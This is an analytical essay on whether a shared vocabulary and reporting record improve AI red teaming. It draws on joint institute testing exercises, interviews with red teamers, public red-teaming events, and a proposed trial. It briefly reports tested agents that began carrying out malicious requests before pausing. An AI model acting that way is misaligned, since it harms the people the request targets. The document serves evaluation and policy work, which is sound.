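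The AI act Colorado passed in 2024 encouraged red teaming without requiring it. According to IAPP, a company could cite "adversarial testing or red teaming" as part of showing that it had complied. A court would still have to decide whether a few hours of informal testing counted.

The term "red teaming" alone is probably too vague to support a fine. But lawmakers can specify what the record must contain while leaving the method flexible. They could require a bank to name the harms it looked for, the version it tested, the people who did the testing and their ties to the bank, the areas nobody tested, and every finding still open. An inspector could check each of these without deciding whether 520 attacks were enough. The first bank already has the documents. The second could still have its engineer test for an afternoon, but it would have to enter "none" for most of its coverage statement,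 and someone would have to sign it.

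## Is there evidence that a shared vocabulary improves practice?

A law that made every bank fill in the same record would assume that common terms make red teaming better. That is plausible, and it ought to be possible to check. If it is true, at least one of the following should happen when teams adopt a shared vocabulary:

- Two teams that see the same leak classify it alike.
- A second laboratory repeats a test and gets the same result.
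- Engineers repair faults sooner.
- Testers miss fewer harms.

The ideal evidence would compare teams that share a vocabulary with similar teams that don't. None of the studies discussed below made this comparison, so they show how people fared with or without common terms, but not how much difference the terms made.

### Do people classify the same answer alike?

Government AI institutes have run several joint tests through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The second, reported in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), covered two models in ten languages. The nine participating members used the same five types of harm, the same criteria for an acceptable reply to each, and the same guide for labelling the replies. They translated more than 6,000 prompts.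 Both a language model and people in the institutes responsible for each language judged the replies.

The judge and the people disagreed on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In four of the ten languages they disagreed on 5% or less. Much of the 81% agreement in Japanese could be chance. People accepted about 80% of replies on average, and two judges who each accepted 80% at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), which is not far below 81%.

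Some of the disagreements were about what a shared word covers. Under the privacy criterion, a reply must not "endorse, enable or encourage" the disclosure of private information. One user asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model replied that it was technically possible if the hair still had its root, and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the reply because it was factual and contained a warning. The human labeller rejected it because so much detail would help the user go ahead.

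Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, had a different problem with a prompt that used *The Waste Land* to test for copyright violations. T.S. Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a response that helped the user did not violate copyright there. The institutes had agreed on the category and the prompt, but copyright law varied between their countries.

Some labellers also changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. When a prompt got different verdicts in English and another language, the replies themselves differed in over 80% of cases. In the rest, the different verdicts may reflect the labellers rather than the replies.

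The network's third exercise tested agents, and disagreement was more common. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages and defined which outcomes would pass. One automated judge's verdicts differed from people's on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another's on 23% to 41%. In some tasks, an agent began to carry out a malicious request and then paused to ask the user a question. People failed the agent for starting the request, while some judges passed it because it hadn't finished.

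People also disagreed with one another about borderline tasks, for example whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some labelled unclear cases "not applicable", while others marked them as a pass or a fail.

Agreement was much better in Singapore and South Korea's test of office agents, where Baek and colleagues used yes-or-no criteria. Reviewers checked a tenth of the runs and disagreed with the judge on 3 of 408 criteria in Singapore's runs and 18 of 408 in South Korea's. One disputed criterion can change the verdict on a whole run, so the share of runs with a disagreement is a fairer comparison with the third exercise. That share was about 8% for Singapore.

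The criteria probably explain some of the improvement. But the tasks had also changed, and the reviewers were checking whether the judge had applied the criteria correctly, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. If the criteria did help, teams would gain more from sharing precise questions than from sharing category names.

Nearly all of these figures compare people with a language model. To learn whether two banks' security teams would file BANK-014 under the same heading, someone would have to give both teams the same findings and compare their answers.

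### Do results repeat in another laboratory?

The test of office agents also bears on repeatability. The two institutes compared results for three models on two sets of tasks, and in five of the six comparisons their results were within five percentage points of each other. The exception was the 23-point gap for one model.

Some individual tasks showed larger differences than those averages. On a task that involved onboarding new staff, one model did everything right in 8 of 10 runs in South Korea's environment but in at most 4 of 10 in Singapore's. Its overall scores in the two environments were nearly the same, so it must have done better in Singapore's version of some other tasks. Chance could account for much of this variation.

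How much the differences matter depends on what the reader wants to know. On the Korean tasks, a different model came first for correctness in Singapore's results than in South Korea's. But both institutes found the same model safest on both sets of tasks, so a company concerned only about leaks would have chosen the same model from either report.

A shared method also has to specify which details of a test everyone must report. The third exercise gathered some evidence on this in a separate strand on hacking. Teams from the UK, the EU and Australia gave two models 119 tasks with the same starting settings, then varied the settings one at a time. Removing one of an agent's tools or rewording its instructions made no significant difference. Raising the temperature worsened one model's performance but didn't affect the other's. The choice of task set had the largest effect.

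In the easier task set, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, so a single attempt at each would have been a poor guide to its performance. But going from five attempts to ten added little precision.

These were tests of ability, and the result about instructions may not hold for red teaming, where Feffer and colleagues found that instructions shift the success rate. But the approach is a good way to keep a reporting form short. Testers can vary a detail and drop it from the form if the results don't change.

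Harmonising a test can also introduce faults. In the third exercise, translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the tool the task relied on, so the tool failed. A reader who saw only the scores might have blamed the model's grasp of the language.

The network completed its first guidance on best practice in 2026. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), says that such agreement should make evaluations easier to compare, but this has not yet been shown. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, explains that the guidance covers tests in which software scores each answer without direct human judgement. The guidance therefore leaves out much of what human red teams do. According to UK AISI,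 the network's members also discussed a template for evaluators' reports but couldn't agree on how flexible it should be.

### Findings that never lead to a repair

The joint exercises were about measurement, so they can't show whether shared terms speed up repairs. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, give some idea of what slows repairs down. They interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or worked closely with those who did. More than half had less than a year's experience of this work.

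Testers typically guessed at the risks, designed a strategy, attacked the system and proposed fixes. After the attack, findings often stalled between the red team and the people who had built the system or were defending it (the "blue team"). In most of the accounts, red teaming began only after developers had built the software, and sometimes just before release, when a serious finding would mean expensive changes.

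On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another team got into the back end of a weather-forecasting system and paused the sensors linked to it. Managers had at first enjoyed the team's fake disaster reports and thought they might suit social media promotion, but later they were furious and ordered the team to stop. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers.

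A shared vocabulary would probably not have kept the weather finding open. The managers seem to have understood the finding well enough, which is why they were angry. The team needed the authority to keep it open, which a written mandate and a rule against managers deleting findings might have provided.

Better forms also wouldn't do much for a company that doesn't want to improve. An engineer at an e-commerce firm told Ren and colleagues that the company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after only the worst. Such a firm could fill in every field of a shared record and still fix as little as possible.

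Ren and colleagues interviewed seventeen people, some of whom recruited others, so the study can't show how common any of this is. Most were testers, and the managers and defenders might have described the same events differently. But the interviews suggest that people who want faster repairs should look at who can overrule a red team before looking at its terminology.

### Who decides what counts as a harm?

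A vocabulary can help testers miss fewer harms only if it has words for the harms that people suffer. Testers gave vague answers when Ren and colleagues asked whom they were protecting, and few had drawn on any research with users. Consulting experts was an imperfect substitute for that research. One team building a therapy chatbot consulted psychologists, but standard psychological questionnaires confused or annoyed users when an AI sent them.

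In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues studied the public's part in red teaming through 26 interviews and visits to three public events, including the one at DEF CON in 2023. The events let people test systems that companies had already built, but gave them no direct say in systems still under development. Participants could therefore supply new examples of a harm but had little influence over what the company counted as a harm. Singh and colleagues ask whether the organisers of such events see the public as people to protect or as a resource to use.

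People can use the same familiar word and still disagree about what it covers. Google had tried to reduce bias in its Gemini image generator by adding terms about diversity to users' requests, so that pictures of chief executives, for example, wouldn't all show white men. In February 2024 the same technique produced images of multiracial German soldiers from the Nazi era. The public argued over how the model should behave, and a tester using a form with a "bias" category could have reported the model for bias whether or not it used the technique.

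The programme in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* was meant to bring in people whom developers usually leave out. The paper cites criticism that in-house teams favour developers' own categories of harm over those that users might describe. It adds that popular lists of risks are too general for most exercises, because norms and values differ from place to place. In late 2024 Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, organised three exercises with public bodies:

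- Any adult living in the US could join the first, which took place online as part of a NIST pilot, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make three models give harmful food advice, nonsensical travel plans or spoilers for films and television.
- The testers for the second came from the 30 highest scorers in the first. They met at a security conference in October, split into two teams and attacked office software, looking for six categories of risk from NIST's AI 600-1.
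- The third, with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, looked for cultural and linguistic bias in nine countries.

In the second exercise, the testers also had to judge how useful the NIST categories were for red teaming. This directly tested a shared vocabulary, but the paper doesn't report what they decided. It concludes that such exercises deliver meaningful results, but it doesn't give failure rates either. To show that the public catches harms that others miss, the organisers would have to compare the public's findings with those of an in-house team that tested the same systems.

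The method of choosing testers may also matter. In the first exercise, people were asked to produce as many violations as possible, which probably favours those who quickly find common failures over those who would notice a rare one.

### Do fixed categories narrow the search?

Critics of a shared vocabulary worry that testers will look only for what it names, and that the people defending the system will prepare for the same list. Ren and colleagues found some support for both concerns. At a social media company, four testers divided a list of keywords among themselves, and their discussions never went beyond it. A tester on a government chatbot received four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. Neither approach is likely to catch a harmful reply that uses none of the listed words.

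Ren and colleagues also report that defence teams that know the categories in advance strengthen the system against them, so attacks from those categories achieve less. If defenders repair every weakness on a list, customers are safer from those attacks, but it is a mistake to treat a clean result on the list as a result for the whole system.

The same preparation can lead testers to avoid the attacks on the list. One manager told a red team to use its imagination, because engineers would already have fixed any attack documented online. The team could have tested this assumption. A team that pursues only new attacks may leave known ones untried, and a list makes those gaps easy to spot. Ren and colleagues accept that taxonomies are useful for this, and suggest that teams use them to compare strategies and find blind spots.

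A keyword list is also much more restrictive than the record for BANK-014, because it prescribes what testers search for, whereas the bank's eleven fields are only for describing what they found. This suggests that standardising only the reporting could meet the objection. Testers would search freely and classify their findings afterwards, marking any that suited none of the categories "fits no category". A team might spend a third of its time on listed risks, so that others can compare the results with their own, and not tell the defenders its plans for the other two-thirds.

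This argument is persuasive in theory, but a form can influence what testers look for even if it wasn't meant to. If managers count findings by category, or if nobody is responsible for fixing problems that fit no category, testers will soon learn to look for problems that fit one.

### A trial that could settle it

One of the institutes could find out by planting flaws in copies of one assistant. Half of the flaws would fit the shared categories and half wouldn't. The institute would assign red teams at random to three groups and give them all the same amount of time:

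| Group | How the team searches | How it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Freely | In its own words |
| Open with shared record | Freely | In the shared record |
| Checklist | By working through the categories | In the shared record |

Engineers who hadn't seen the tests would then make timed repairs to the assistant, using only the reports. Two people would independently classify each finding.

If the second group found as many of the unlisted flaws as the first, and engineers were quicker to fix what it found, that would be good evidence that teams can standardise reporting without narrowing the search. If it found fewer, the form itself would be hindering the search. The third group's results would show what teams lose by using the categories as a checklist.

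The trial would have to be fairly large. If teams that search and report freely find half of the unlisted flaws, each group needs about 170 opportunities to find one for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 35%. With ten unlisted flaws for each team to look for, that means 17 teams per group. The trial would probably need more teams than that, because a strong team will tend to find several flaws, so the results within a team aren't independent.

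Until someone funds such a trial, companies can learn something from their own records. The bank could count the findings its testers mark as fitting no category, and check whether the failures customers report fall within the categories it tested. If the testers' count drops to zero while customers keep reporting failures outside every category, the form is probably limiting what the testers look for.
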